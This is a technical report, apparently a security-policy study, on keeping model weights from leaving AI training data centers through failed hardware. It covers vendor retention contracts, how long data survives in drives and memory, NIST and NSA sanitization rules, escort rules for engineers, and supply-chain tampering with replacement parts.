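The comprehensive version appears to include GPUs. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2020), written for the DGX A100, applies it to "all components within the covered system", and NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023) extends the service to the DGX H100. Neither datasheet gives a price. In 2020, NVIDIA let each distributor or partner decide whether to sell the service. A buyer of GB200 or GB300 systems should therefore get written confirmation that the service covers a complete compute tray, including the healthy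 GPUs.

Other server makers' standard contracts are much less useful for accelerators:

| Supplier and contract | Drives | Memory and system boards | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DGX, comprehensive retention | Yes | Yes | Apparently yes |
| HPE, comprehensive retention | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dell, standard component retention | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dell, separate GPU retention | No | No | Yes, up to a limit |

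HPE lets customers keep failed memory, network cards, controllers, switches, processors and system boards. The customer has to tell HPE before the replacement, record the details on the part's label and then destroy or permanently retire it. But customers must return failed GPUs, GPU trays, baseboards with built-in GPUs and "superchips", which combine a processor with one or more GPUs. The parts they must return include every component with HBM in a typical AI server.

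HPE also limits retention to parts that it replaces because of a malfunction, according to a service data sheet. This could be a problem with silent data corruption, because the contract would not provide a free replacement for a part that passes every test but that the operator no longer trusts.

Dell's *Keep Your Hard Drive for Enterprise/Keep Your Components for Enterprise* (2023) similarly excludes GPUs and GPU baseboards in PowerEdge servers. Dell's *KYHD and KYC for Enterprise* (2024) makes an exception for US federal customers, who can pay an extra fee to keep a GPU.

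#### The limits on Dell's GPU contract

Dell's *Keep Your GPU* (2024), marked for federal use, sets unusually specific terms for keeping defective GPUs. The customer must buy a separate contract for each server before its first covered repair. Each contract allows only one repair during its term, and the customer can keep no more than 5% of the GPUs under such contracts. Any defective GPUs beyond that limit must go back to Dell.

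For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a 5% allowance would let the site keep 5,000 GPUs, or an average of 4.6 a day over a three-year warranty. GPU and GPU-memory problems interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job at a rate equivalent to about nine a day for 100,000 GPUs, but some of those GPUs would have recovered without being replaced. The allowance would last three years only if no more than about half of these interruptions led to a replacement.

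The limit of one repair per server would take effect sooner. If 5,000 GPUs failed one at a time, at random, across 12,500 servers, about 880 would be in a server that had already used its one repair. Failures tend to cluster in a few machines, so the actual number would probably be higher.

Dell can also cancel the contract if a customer's claims materially exceed normal failure rates, and the contract excludes safety recalls and replacements that Dell starts itself. A defective batch of GPUs could lead to any of these, and the site might then have to return hundreds of GPUs at once, even though it had paid to keep them.

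If a customer accidentally returns a GPU that it was entitled to keep, Dell becomes the owner and has no obligation to return or erase it. A secure site therefore needs its own checks on outgoing shipments, even if its contract lets it keep parts.

Vendors likely want failed GPUs back because the parts are expensive and a GPU with a minor fault may be worth refurbishing. NVIDIA also uses returned GPUs to reproduce failures and improve later products. An operator that keeps every failed GPU loses some of that analysis and may have to work out for itself whether a batch is defective.

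### Operators that design their own chips

Google designs its own TPUs, so it does not need an outside chip vendor's approval before replacing one. It can decide how much to test a failed chip, whether to destroy it and how many spares to keep. It can also diagnose a fault without sending application details to another company.

Google may still depend on suppliers' warranties for some of the memory, drives and ordinary processors in its TPU systems. It has published little about who repairs failed TPUs or where they go afterwards, so its arrangements are difficult to compare with a GPU buyer's, though they may be more secure. For the NVIDIA GPUs that it rents to cloud customers, Google's instructions still call for NVIDIA's bug report.

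### What large buyers may negotiate

These terms are for standard customers. A company that orders 100,000 accelerators can negotiate its own, and such contracts are mostly private. Even the published terms allow some exceptions: NVIDIA can waive a return in writing, Dell offers federal buyers an option that its standard contract excludes, and Lenovo lets customers do their own maintenance.

A large buyer could reasonably ask for longer return deadlines, resident engineers, access to GPU spares and the right to keep every data-bearing component. It might also agree with the vendor in advance on which log fields it can remove. The buyer should expect to pay for these terms because they would shift costs to the vendor, which would lose parts it could otherwise refurbish.

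Under Dell's GPU terms, the service description overrides any conflicting part of the customer's broader agreement with Dell. A general promise that the customer may keep sensitive hardware might therefore not remove the 5% limit, so even a buyer with considerable bargaining power would need to get the limit itself changed.

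## Data left in removed parts and how it is erased or destroyed

Whatever contract a site signs, some failed parts will eventually leave it, whole or in pieces. The risk that a part carries data out depends mainly on whether it keeps data without power. Non-volatile memory, such as the flash in a solid-state drive, can keep data for years, while volatile memory, such as a server's main memory, loses it soon after the power goes off. Many boards have both kinds, so staff could overlook a small flash chip among the volatile memory.

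### How much of a model each part can hold

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. The table compares this with the capacity of common parts, listed roughly in order of concern. The main-memory figure comes from Lablup's servers, and Supermicro's *Secure AI* gives 288 gigabytes of HBM for each GPU on an eight-GPU Blackwell board. The other capacities are round numbers chosen for illustration.

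| Part | Keeps data without power? | Capacity | Share of the model that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Yes | 8 TB | All of it, four times over |
| Flash storage on a network card | Yes | 128 GB | 6.4% |
| Firmware chip | Yes | 64 MB | 0.003% |
| Drive inside a switch | Yes | 128 GB | 6.4% |
| Main memory of one server | No | 2.2 TB | All of it |
| HBM of one GPU | No | 288 GB | 14.4% |
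| HBM on an eight-GPU board | No | 2.3 TB | All of it |

These are upper limits, and most parts in a training cluster hold far less of the model.

#### Drives

A full checkpoint is bigger than the weights because it includes the optimizer state. A common setup stores three extra four-byte numbers per parameter, which brings the total to 14 terabytes. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the weights, which fit easily on one 8-terabyte drive. Rounding each weight to four bits would shrink the model to 0.5 terabytes, with some loss of quality.

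Whether a drive holds the whole model depends on what it is used for. In Meta's fault-tolerance test, each copy of the model was spread over 1,024 servers. If each server saved an equal slice of a 14-terabyte checkpoint to its own drive, the slice would be about 14 gigabytes, including 2 gigabytes of weights, or a thousandth of the model. Later checkpoints would mostly add newer versions of the same slice. But a single drive could hold all the weights if it is in a server that loads finished models for testing, or if it is one of the encrypted drives that Thiergart and colleagues require for moving large amounts of data out of the most protected part of the network.

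Drives may also hold training data, source code and cached files. If a site relied on records of what each drive has stored, one mistake in them might release a complete model. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends assuming that any storage device holds information as sensitive as the system it came from.

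#### Network cards, controllers and switches

Some network cards have their own processor, memory and flash storage, and run a separate operating system. The flash typically holds network settings, logs and login details. If the card also handles the server's storage traffic, pieces of checkpoints pass through its memory, and some could end up in its flash.

The baseboard management controller stores little data, but its flash memory may hold valuable account names, passwords and certificates. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that technicians can get full access to the server through this controller. Other chips on the motherboard store startup code and the certificates that the server uses to check its operating system.

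A thief would need more than 31,000 firmware chips of 64 megabytes each to carry the 2-terabyte model. But one chip could hold two million encryption keys, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key to decrypt it.

Switches hold the traffic passing through them in volatile buffers, so it disappears when they lose power. Their internal drives hold settings, logs and credentials that could help an attacker map the cluster. Some designs also encrypt the traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Blackwell GPUs in a server can encrypt the data they exchange. The equivalent mode on the older Hopper GPUs leaves that data unencrypted.

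#### Main memory and accelerators

Main memory and HBM can hold an entire model, but they keep data only while powered and briefly afterwards. With the model spread over 8,192 GPUs, as in Meta's test, each GPU's share of the weights is about 244 megabytes. Each GPU also briefly holds larger pieces, because it copies weights from other GPUs to compute each layer. In a server that runs a finished model, one eight-GPU board may hold all the weights.

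Accelerators also keep a little permanent data, such as memory-error records and the fuse settings from NVIDIA's HBM repair. This data describes the hardware and not the model, but cutting the power does not erase it.

### Whether memory keeps data after a power cut

Main memory and HBM are dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks, so the computer normally refreshes it every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Most cells can keep their data much longer without a refresh, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023). It cites an experiment by Halderman and colleagues in which a DRAM chip cooled to −50°C kept 99.9% of its data for minutes without power.

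At ordinary temperatures, the data fades much sooner, within a few seconds according to *Dataplant* (2019). *We Can Remember It for You Wholesale* (2009) covers memory more generally, including static random-access memory (SRAM), the type in processor caches. It reports that decay takes several seconds to begin and several more to finish, with large differences between chips. An attacker therefore has to restore power quickly, as *CODIC* (2021) points out, or keep the chip cold.

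Engineers call this a cold boot attack, and *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, still treats it as a concern for modern systems. Many computers scramble the data in their memory, partly to improve electrical signals, but *Dataplant* reports that scrambling is not secure against these attacks. Encryption protects the data much better. In confidential computing, which shields a program's data even from the server's administrators, the processor encrypts the program's main memory. A stolen memory module would then contain only encrypted data and not the key.

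Earlier attacks usually required the attacker to run software on the chip. *Chypothermia* (2026) describes a way to read memory at extremely low temperatures through physical measurements, without running any code, so a part too damaged to start up might still be readable. But the method cannot recover data that has already faded from the chip.

Transistors age slightly differently depending on the values they have stored, and some attacks use the traces this leaves to recover data. These traces could outlast a power cut. Training changes the weights every 20 seconds or so, so it should leave weaker traces than running the same finished model for months. This is only an inference, since nobody appears to have measured the effect in an accelerator's memory.

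#### The missing test for HBM

No published experiment appears to have recovered data from HBM after a power cut. Its contents should fade gradually, like those of other DRAM, but they would be harder to read because HBM is sealed in the same package as the processor, so an attacker cannot simply move it to another machine. The attacker would have to restart the accelerator, which might clear its memory, or open the package in a laboratory before the data faded. These obstacles suggest the risk is low, but confirming that would require a test.

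Vendors' security features offer limited reassurance. Thiergart and colleagues point out that data is unencrypted in accelerator memory during computation. Commercial threat models (the lists of attacks a product is meant to resist) also exclude sophisticated physical attacks, which would almost certainly include laboratory work on a removed GPU. Thiergart and colleagues say these models exclude physical attacks in general, but Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only sophisticated ones and include "basic physical attacks", such as tapping the connection between the processor and a GPU.

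The NVIDIA paper is also unclear about whether the memory itself is encrypted. It says that resetting a GPU destroys the keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but elsewhere it describes the GPU decrypting data before processing it in protected memory. A site should therefore assume that data in HBM is readable until it has had time to fade.

### NIST's three levels of erasure

The final version of NIST's guideline, SP 800-88 Revision 2, came out in September 2025 and replaced the 2014 edition. NIST wrote it mainly for US federal agencies, but companies can adopt it voluntarily. The July 2025 draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard defines three levels of sanitization:

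- **Clear** overwrites or resets every storage location that the user can reach. It protects against simple attempts to recover data through the device's normal interface.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, but may leave the device usable.
- **Destroy** also defeats laboratory techniques, and leaves the device permanently unable to store data.

Clearing is not enough for a solid-state drive that has held a valuable model, because the drive has spare flash that the user cannot reach and moves data around to spread wear evenly. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of flash, of which the user can reach only 900. An 8-terabyte drive with the same proportions would have another 1.1 terabytes out of reach, enough for more than half of the example model.

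Purging usually relies on special commands that also reach the spare areas. The site has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them correctly. A strong magnetic field can erase many older hard disks but does not reliably erase flash.

Physically destroying a storage device can leave readable fragments. The draft advises against shredding or pulverizing devices for all but the least sensitive data, because newer devices pack more data into each piece. If a flash chip stored 128 gigabytes on 80 square millimeters of silicon, a fragment two millimeters on each side would hold 6.4 gigabytes, or about 3 billion model parameters. Reading the fragment would be extremely difficult, particularly if the data was encrypted, but a well-funded state might be willing to try.

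NIST removed most of the instructions for particular techniques from the final version. For techniques other than cryptographic erase, it refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, to specifications from the US National Security Agency (NSA), or to another standard their organization has approved. A site therefore needs at least one more document before it can write a procedure for its technicians.

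#### When a returned part leaves the owner's control

Chandramouli and Hibbard consider a device still under its owner's control if a contractor repairs it under an agreement that protects the data, or works on it at the owner's site under supervision. They consider a device exchanged under warranty outside the owner's control because it will not come back.

NVIDIA's advance replacement is an exchange, so by this definition the site loses control of the failed GPU when it ships the part. A confidentiality agreement for a repair would change the part's formal status, but someone could still steal it in transit.

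Erasure by the vendor has the same weakness, because the data is exposed during shipping. In *Questions*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, the owner of a DGX Spark desktop computer asked whether to wipe it before returning it and was told that the drive would be wiped after NVIDIA received the machine. That risk may be acceptable for a personal computer.

The draft also recommends a certificate for each erased device, listing the serial number, the method, the tool and its version, and the name of the person who checked the result. A site that handles dozens of parts a day would probably fill in most of this with a barcode scanner. The certificates are useful only if the site also records when each part entered and left service, because otherwise nobody will notice a drive that disappeared before it reached the erasure room.

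### Encryption and drives that no longer respond

Cryptographic erase is a form of purging that destroys the encryption key and leaves the encrypted data in place. It usually takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive. Many drives encrypt everything automatically, and users cannot turn this off. According to Chandramouli and Hibbard, the method is suitable only under certain conditions:

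- The drive encrypted all the sensitive data before storing it.
- The encryption is strong, and an accredited program has tested the software or hardware that performs it.
- The site knows where the keys are and can destroy every copy, including backups.
- The drive has a clear command for erasing the key, and staff know how to use it.

A failed drive can be hard to erase because it may not respond to commands. If it stores its own encryption key, both the key and the encrypted data are still inside. Someone who repaired the drive's electronics might then be able to read the data, unless a password or another key kept elsewhere also protected it. According to the draft, destruction may be the only option for a failed device.

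Partial failures are harder to spot because a drive can appear to work even though some of its storage no longer responds. An erase command might then report success without erasing all the data.

A site can prepare for drive failures by keeping a second key outside each drive. The drive encrypts its data with an internal key, and the outside key encrypts the internal one. Destroying the outside key makes the data unreadable, even if the drive no longer starts. The draft counts this as cryptographic erase. Each drive should have its own outside key, so that the site can retire one drive without making data on the others unreadable.

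This arrangement makes the key server a more attractive target. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that a forgotten backup of a key could later unlock a drive that everyone believed was erased. The final guideline addresses this, and NIST's summary describes keys managed outside the device as "potentially acceptable". The site would also have to destroy any failed drives from the key server, since they may hold the keys to thousands of other drives.

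Encrypted drives still carry some risk after they leave the site. A thief could keep one for years in case someone finds a flaw in the encryption. Model weights may lose much of their value in that time, but a site that expects a determined state attacker might prefer not to let the drives leave.

Destroying every failed drive should be practical. At the rate seen in Meta's later run, drives would cause only about 1.3 interruptions a day in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, and an on-site machine could destroy several times that many drives.

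### The NSA's rules for classified equipment

NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), issued in February, sets stricter rules for the agency's own staff and contractors and covers everything from paper to solid-state storage. A private AI company would not normally have to follow it, but it is a useful benchmark for a site that expects attacks from foreign intelligence services.

For solid-state storage, the manual allows disintegration in a machine that the NSA has approved for that type of device, or incineration above 500°C. It does not list overwriting or cryptographic erase, although the NSA's separate lists of approved equipment may include other methods. Before destroying a device, staff remove any labels that show what it was used for. An official must review and declassify the remains before they can leave for disposal or recycling.

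Volatile memory is much easier to sanitize. Staff can sanitize DRAM, SRAM and volatile programmable chips by removing all power, including backup batteries, for at least an hour. The manual's procedure also includes holding down the power button after unplugging the equipment, to drain any remaining charge. The manual does not allow this method for newer types of memory that keep data without power, some of which have "RAM" in their names.

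Researchers found that data lasted for seconds at ordinary temperatures, so a one-hour wait is more than long enough for normal DRAM. The rule would also be easy for a training site to follow. If technicians removed 80 parts a day and kept each one unpowered for an hour, only three or four would be waiting at any time. The main remaining risk would be somebody cooling a part or restoring its power right after removal, so a second person should watch each part during the hour.

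The manual has no entry for a server motherboard or an accelerator board. Its closest example is a hybrid drive, which combines a magnetic disk with flash. If staff take one apart, they have to treat its circuit board as solid-state storage. For equipment that the manual doesn't cover, readers should ask the NSA's sanitization research center, and contractors should follow instructions from the government office that oversees their security.

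The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues has a similar gap. It suggests that accelerators could erase sensitive data when they detect tampering, but it has no specific rule for erasing or disposing of failed parts. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and its authors expect later versions to build on existing government rules. A site planning its repair process now would have to write its own rules for erasing and disposing of failed parts.

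### Whether these methods suit an accelerator board

Removing power erases most of an accelerator's memory, because HBM is DRAM and the caches are SRAM, and both need power to hold data. Firmware and error records are stored in permanent memory chips, which removing power doesn't erase. Under the NSA's rules, staff would have to destroy those chips, even though they hold very little data.

Destroying the whole board is difficult, and with a GB300 tray it would also destroy the three working GPUs beside the failed one. A machine approved for destroying drives is not automatically approved for accelerators, and an eight-GPU board is much larger than a drive and has heavy metal cooling parts. Technicians would probably have to remove the cooling parts and cut the board into sections first. Incineration would need an industrial furnace with equipment to clean the fumes. Few data centers have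 one, and using an outside contractor would mean transporting intact boards, which the site is trying to avoid.

Treating each type of memory separately would be more practical. The site could leave the board unpowered for an hour and then deal only with its permanent memory. Staff would need a complete list of the board's memory chips, which manufacturers sometimes provide in a document called a statement of volatility. The NSA recommends requesting this document when staff cannot identify a device's memory. Chandramouli and Hibbard caution buyers to compare these statements carefully because vendors describe volatility in different ways.

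Removing the permanent memory chips would stop the board from working, and the vendor might refuse to accept it. Rewriting the chips would be better, but the site would need the vendor's tools. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer. This makes it harder for an attacker to hide data in the firmware, but it also prevents the site from overwriting that memory with its own pattern. The vendor would have to supply an approved blank image and a way for the site to check that the chip contains nothing else.

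A site has the most influence over data erasure before it buys the hardware. It could require the vendor to supply a full statement of volatility, a tool for clearing permanent memory and a written description of what happens to HBM at startup. Vendors may have to design some of this into the hardware, so asking after the first GPU fails will probably be too late.

### What the vendor can no longer learn

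Under a media-retention contract, a site can destroy a failed part and still get a replacement, but the vendor then cannot examine the part to find out why it failed. Tests on an intact part can show whether the fault was in the processor, the memory, a solder joint or the cooling, and whether other parts from the same batch are likely to fail.

The loss is small if thousands of other customers return the same type of GPU, since the vendor can learn from those units. It is much larger for a site that is the first to use a new accelerator or has a custom design. Faults that silently corrupt data are especially hard to study without the original hardware, because some appear only with particular inputs.

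If a board failed because somebody tampered with it, destroying it can also destroy the evidence. Thiergart and colleagues call for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. The site could use the same equipment to inspect suspicious parts before destroying them.

The vendor doesn't need every failed part to find a common fault. If one failure in five has the same cause, a random sample of ten failed parts has an 89% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a sample of 20 has a 99% chance. If the cause is behind only one failure in 100, a sample of ten has about a 10% chance.

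Vendor engineers could therefore examine a small sample inside the site, with equipment that stays there. This would preserve much of the benefit for common faults without sending any parts out. It would work less well for rare faults and for tests that need a specialized laboratory. In those cases, the site would have to decide whether the diagnosis was worth the risk of releasing an intact part.

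### Which parts could leave the site

The right treatment depends on the attacker. The table gives one reasonable policy for a commercial site that wants to return parts where it can, and a stricter one for a site that follows the NSA's approach.

| Part | Commercial site | Stricter site |
|---|---|---|
| Working drive | Whole, after a purge | Fragments only |
| Dead drive | Whole only if the site has destroyed an outside key, otherwise fragments | Fragments only |
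| Network card with its own storage | Whole, after the vendor's erase procedure and a check | Fragments only |
| Motherboard or management controller | Whole, if staff can erase all permanent memory | Fragments only |
| Switch | Whole, without its internal drive and after a reset | Fragments, unless staff can remove all permanent memory |
| Ordinary memory module | Whole, after an hour without power | The same, after destroying any permanent memory chip |
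| Accelerator | Probably whole, after an hour without power and a check of permanent memory | Keep or destroy |

Optical modules, which a site may have to replace often, should be among the easiest parts to release. They usually have only a small memory for identification and settings, and staff could compare its contents with a known good copy. That memory is big enough to hold an encryption key, so staff at a strict site would still want to check or destroy it.

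The accelerator row is the least certain because the case for release rests on tests of other kinds of DRAM and on vendors' descriptions that outsiders can only partly check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together NVIDIA's security design from incomplete sources. Only the driver's kernel module was open source, and the paper speculates about parts that its researchers couldn't test.

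Vendors could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing measurements of how long HBM keeps data at different temperatures and a list of every permanent memory chip on the board. Until they do, a site that expects attacks from a well-funded state has good reason to keep its failed accelerators, even if most are probably blank within a minute of losing power.

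## Rules for outside engineers, tools and replacement parts entering a secure site

A site that never lets a failed accelerator leave still has to bring in a replacement, and sometimes an engineer with the tools to install it. The US government wrote rules for such visits long before large AI clusters existed, and newer standards for AI sites build on them.

### NIST's maintenance controls

The main rules are in SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from NIST. Federal agencies have to use the catalog, and private companies can adopt it. Each control is a requirement with blanks that the organization fills in, such as who approves an action or how often staff review a list. Many controls have enhancements, which are extra requirements for systems that need more protection. The table summarizes the maintenance controls and some of their enhancements, with an example of each from a training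 cluster.

| Control | What the site has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled maintenance (MA-2) | Approve, monitor and record repairs, then check that security measures still work | Turn Secure Boot back on after a diagnostic that needed it off |
| Maintenance tools (MA-3) | Approve tools, inspect them for tampering and scan test media for malicious code | Scan the USB drive that holds the Field Diagnostic |
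| Nonlocal maintenance (MA-4) | Approve, record and close each repair session over a network | Update firmware through the baseboard management controller |
| Maintenance personnel (MA-5) | List the people who may do repairs, and supervise anyone without authorization | Escort a vendor's engineer |
| Timely maintenance (MA-6) | Obtain support or spares within a set time after a failure | Keep spare compute trays on site |
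| Field maintenance (MA-7) | Restrict repairs of chosen equipment to trusted facilities | Open damaged boards only in a secure workshop |

A repair record should normally include the date and time, the work done, the names of the workers and their escort, and the parts removed or replaced. A designated official has to approve every part that leaves for repair or replacement. With dozens of faults a day, that official could easily start approving requests without reading them. A NIST enhancement covers automated records, which would let software block a removal when, for example, nobody has logged that a drive was erased.

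Tools need checking both when they enter and when they leave. NIST warns that they can carry malicious code into a facility without the knowledge of the person bringing them. Equipment that may have picked up the site's information can leave only if staff confirm that it holds none, erase or destroy it, or obtain an exemption. Otherwise it must stay inside, which is probably the simplest option for laptops and USB drives.

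Scanning is a weak defense against a capable state, because scanners mostly detect malicious code that has already been seen. A site can also check the vendor's digital signature on a diagnostic program, which shows that nobody has altered the file since the vendor signed it, but the program may still need full administrator rights, as NVIDIA's bug-report script does. NIST has separate enhancements for monitoring such tools and keeping them up to date, though at an isolated site each update is another piece of outside software to inspect.

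NIST's limits on remote ("nonlocal") maintenance still apply after a site cuts its outside connections, because they also cover work over an internal network. An employee who updates a server's firmware from the control room therefore needs approval, a strong login and a record of the session. One enhancement requires the computer used for remote service to be about as secure as the system it services. Otherwise, staff have to remove the component and erase it before the service, then inspect it for malicious software before reconnecting it. The same rule would be sensible for any part that comes back from a repair shop, although NIST did not write it for warranty returns.

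Field maintenance is the one control that could work against isolation. NIST restricts this maintenance to trusted facilities because repairs at an operating site may be less rigorous than repairs at a depot. Sending equipment from a training site to an outside depot would create the exposure that isolation is meant to prevent, so the trusted facility would have to be a workshop inside the secure area.

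### Uncleared engineers in classified facilities

For systems that hold classified information, NIST's enhancements require maintenance staff to have security clearances for the most sensitive information on the system. They must also be US citizens, with exceptions for cleared foreign nationals on systems that allied governments own or share. Somebody without the right clearance can still do a repair under two conditions:

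1. An escort supervises the work. The escort must have full clearance and enough technical knowledge to understand the repair.
2. Before the work starts, staff clear all volatile memory in the system and remove or disconnect all permanent storage.

An older Defense Department rule, reproduced by STIG Viewer, required the escort to log the visitor's name, employer and clearance level, the equipment involved, the start and stop times, and a summary of the work.

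The second condition is hard to meet on an AI server. Cutting the power clears the HBM and main memory, and staff can remove the drives, but they usually cannot remove the flash chips on the motherboard and network cards. NIST allows the site to use other safeguards when it cannot erase or remove a component. The site also has to decide what counts as "the system". If the system is the whole cluster, one visit would require clearing the memory of 100,000 accelerators.

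A practical solution would be to disconnect the faulty server, remove its drives and move it to a separate repair room, where the engineer cannot see or touch anything else. This would not work for a leaking coolant pipe in a rack, or for a fault that appears only when the server exchanges data with others. For those repairs, the engineer has to work among running machines, so the escort matters much more.

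Some government baselines are less strict. FedRAMP's *Maintenance*, guidance for companies that sell cloud services to US agencies, requires the escort at its Class C level but not the clearing of memory and storage. A company could therefore meet that baseline while letting an escorted engineer work on a server with its drives still installed. Anyone relying on a site's claim to follow NIST's controls should ask which enhancements it has adopted.

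NIST also requires authorization for anyone who works unescorted near the system, such as cleaners and building maintenance staff. In a liquid-cooled cluster, this includes the contractors who service pumps and pipes.

#### Files for the vendor

An engineer's visit often ends with a request for logs. DCSA (2020), from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, gives contractors that run classified systems a procedure for moving files to a less secure system. A trained employee reviews every file, copies the files to factory-fresh media and records which files left. The standard procedure accepts five formats: plain text, web pages and three types of image. Files in any other format need conversion or a special exception.

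For Unix systems, DCSA tells reviewers to treat any unintelligible data as classified and to review compressed archives in uncompressed form. Under those rules, a site could release most of NVIDIA's bug report after somebody had read it. The low-level firmware dump for Blackwell GPUs would probably have to stay on site, although Google Cloud considers it essential for diagnosis. A site that adopted this procedure would probably have some faults that nobody outside could diagnose.

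### Standards written for AI sites

Thiergart and colleagues' standard is named after Security Level 5, the highest of five levels in RAND's 2024 report on model weights. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, published version 0.1 in March 2026. The group's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, AI companies will be able to reach this level within six months of deciding to do so.

Thiergart and colleagues place all the computers on the protected network inside Red Zones, rooms built to standards adapted from those for US intelligence facilities. They sort staff into five sensitivity levels. Under control PE-2(3), only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and employees one level down, needs a continuous escort from the highest level, and the site must log everything they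 do.

The draft does not specify how the two requirements combine during a vendor's visit. The visitor is not an authorized person, so the most natural reading is that a second employee must be present in addition to the escort. That would roughly double the escort hours needed, unless the second employee could watch several repairs in the same room.

The highest level is meant for custodians of model weights, so it is an odd requirement for escorts. Escorts need to understand server repairs and be trustworthy around the hardware, but they don't need access to the weights. RAND's 2024 report recommends reducing how many people have that access. A site could follow both documents by giving escorts the same vetting as custodians but no login to the systems that hold the model. A later version of the standard could make this distinction explicit.

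The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones, which rules out phones and most ordinary laptops. It allows the most protected systems, called Weight Enclaves, to run only software that the operator has tested and signed. The operator would therefore have to approve a new version of the Field Diagnostic before anyone could use it there, so the site should test new versions as they come out, before a GPU fails.

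Version 0.1 has no chapter on maintenance or on protecting storage media because it covers only measures with long lead times. It leaves those topics to the complete standard, which will build mainly on Impact Level 6, a Defense Department baseline for classified cloud systems. But government baselines are designed for systems that need far fewer repairs than a large AI cluster, so copying their maintenance rules unchanged may not be enough.

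The limits on physical access in RAND's 2026 report on inference data centers are easier to accept at those sites than in a training cluster, because when a server running one copy of a finished model fails, other copies can usually keep working. But a single inference board may hold all the weights, so each repair can expose more of the model than a repair in a training cluster would.

NIST's draft SP 800-239 covers the computing side of an AI data center. Guo and Tomlinson published it on July 27, 2026, and accepted comments until September 25. They recommend redundant hardware, checkpoints and software that works around faults to handle failures that come daily or even hourly. They also list dishonest contractors and tampered components among the threats. But they leave personnel, the supply chain and the physical building to a separate project, so the draft has no procedure for technicians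 who replace failed parts.

This split is understandable, because different specialists write the rules for software, buildings and staff. But the failure rate determines how many people and parts enter the site, and a rule that works for one vendor visit a month may be unworkable for ten a day. A group that writes access rules without the failure data could easily miss this problem.

### Replacement parts as a way in

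A replacement part can carry an attacker's hardware or software into a site even when no suspicious person enters. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors, and that high demand for AI hardware has made its supply chain less secure. Firmware is an attractive target because it starts before the operating system and has extensive control over the machine. Malicious firmware can remain after the software is reinstalled or the drive is replaced. If it infects the baseboard management controller, it can also change startup settings and install more firmware.

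At an isolated site, a tampered part can't send stolen data out over a network. It could still sabotage training, or store data until somebody removes the part. An attacker could design it to fail after a few months, so that it would leave the site through the normal repair process. Sixteen of the network cards described earlier, each with 128 gigabytes of flash, could hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model if each collected a different piece. A single card could hold the encryption keys. Destroying the storage on outgoing parts would stop this kind of theft even if every incoming inspection had failed.

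#### Signed firmware and attestation

Thiergart and colleagues rely mainly on one rule to keep out malicious firmware, which is that the manufacturer must sign all accelerator firmware. The accelerator checks the signature with a key built into the chip, so even somebody with full control of the server cannot install altered firmware. This does not help if an attacker steals the manufacturer's signing key or persuades an employee to misuse it. An old version with a known flaw may also have a valid signature, so the chip should refuse to install it.

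Attestation, which checks a chip's firmware against approved versions, works in four steps:

1. As the accelerator starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of firmware.
2. It signs the fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer put in the chip.
3. Another computer checks the signature, which shows that the report came from a genuine chip.
4. That computer compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions.

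An isolated site would have to import the approved list and any notices that the manufacturer had withdrawn a key. If the list was out of date, a legitimate part could fail the check, as happened when older drivers did not recognize NVIDIA's HBM repair.

Attestation shows less about the physical board than about the chip and its firmware. A refurbished accelerator can have a genuine chip and approved firmware even if somebody has added a small component next to the chip. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker who changes the chip during manufacturing could bypass all its other protections. A site therefore still needs the physical inspections that the draft requires for critical hardware.

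The draft requires accelerators to block the rest of the server from reading their protected memory, and to encrypt the data they exchange. If both protections worked, a tampered motherboard could read only encrypted data. The same would be true of a tampered optical module if the encryption covered its cable. The site could then concentrate its most expensive inspections on accelerators and the few other parts that handle unencrypted data or keys. Current hardware does not fully support this approach. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends partly on the server's processor.

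### Whether sample checks suit a daily supply of spares

The draft requires operators to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the server cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A sample makes sense for a large order from one production line, because testing a handful of chips will reveal a design flaw that affects all of them.

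Each refurbished spare has its own history, so testing one reveals almost nothing about the next. A spare may have come from another customer, passed through two repair shops and spent a week with a courier. An attacker may also tamper with a single part, particularly if the shipping label shows that it is going to a secure site.

If staff inspect a random share p of incoming parts, the chance that they inspect at least one of k tampered parts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table assumes that an inspection always detects tampering.

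| Share of parts inspected | 1 tampered part | 5 tampered parts | 16 tampered parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 81% |
| 25% | 25% | 76% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sampling would therefore be fairly good at catching an attempt to steal the whole model with 16 network cards, but poor at catching the one card an attacker needs to steal a key or sabotage a run. Real inspections will also miss some tampering. If they detect only half of it, inspecting every part gives the same protection as the 50% row.

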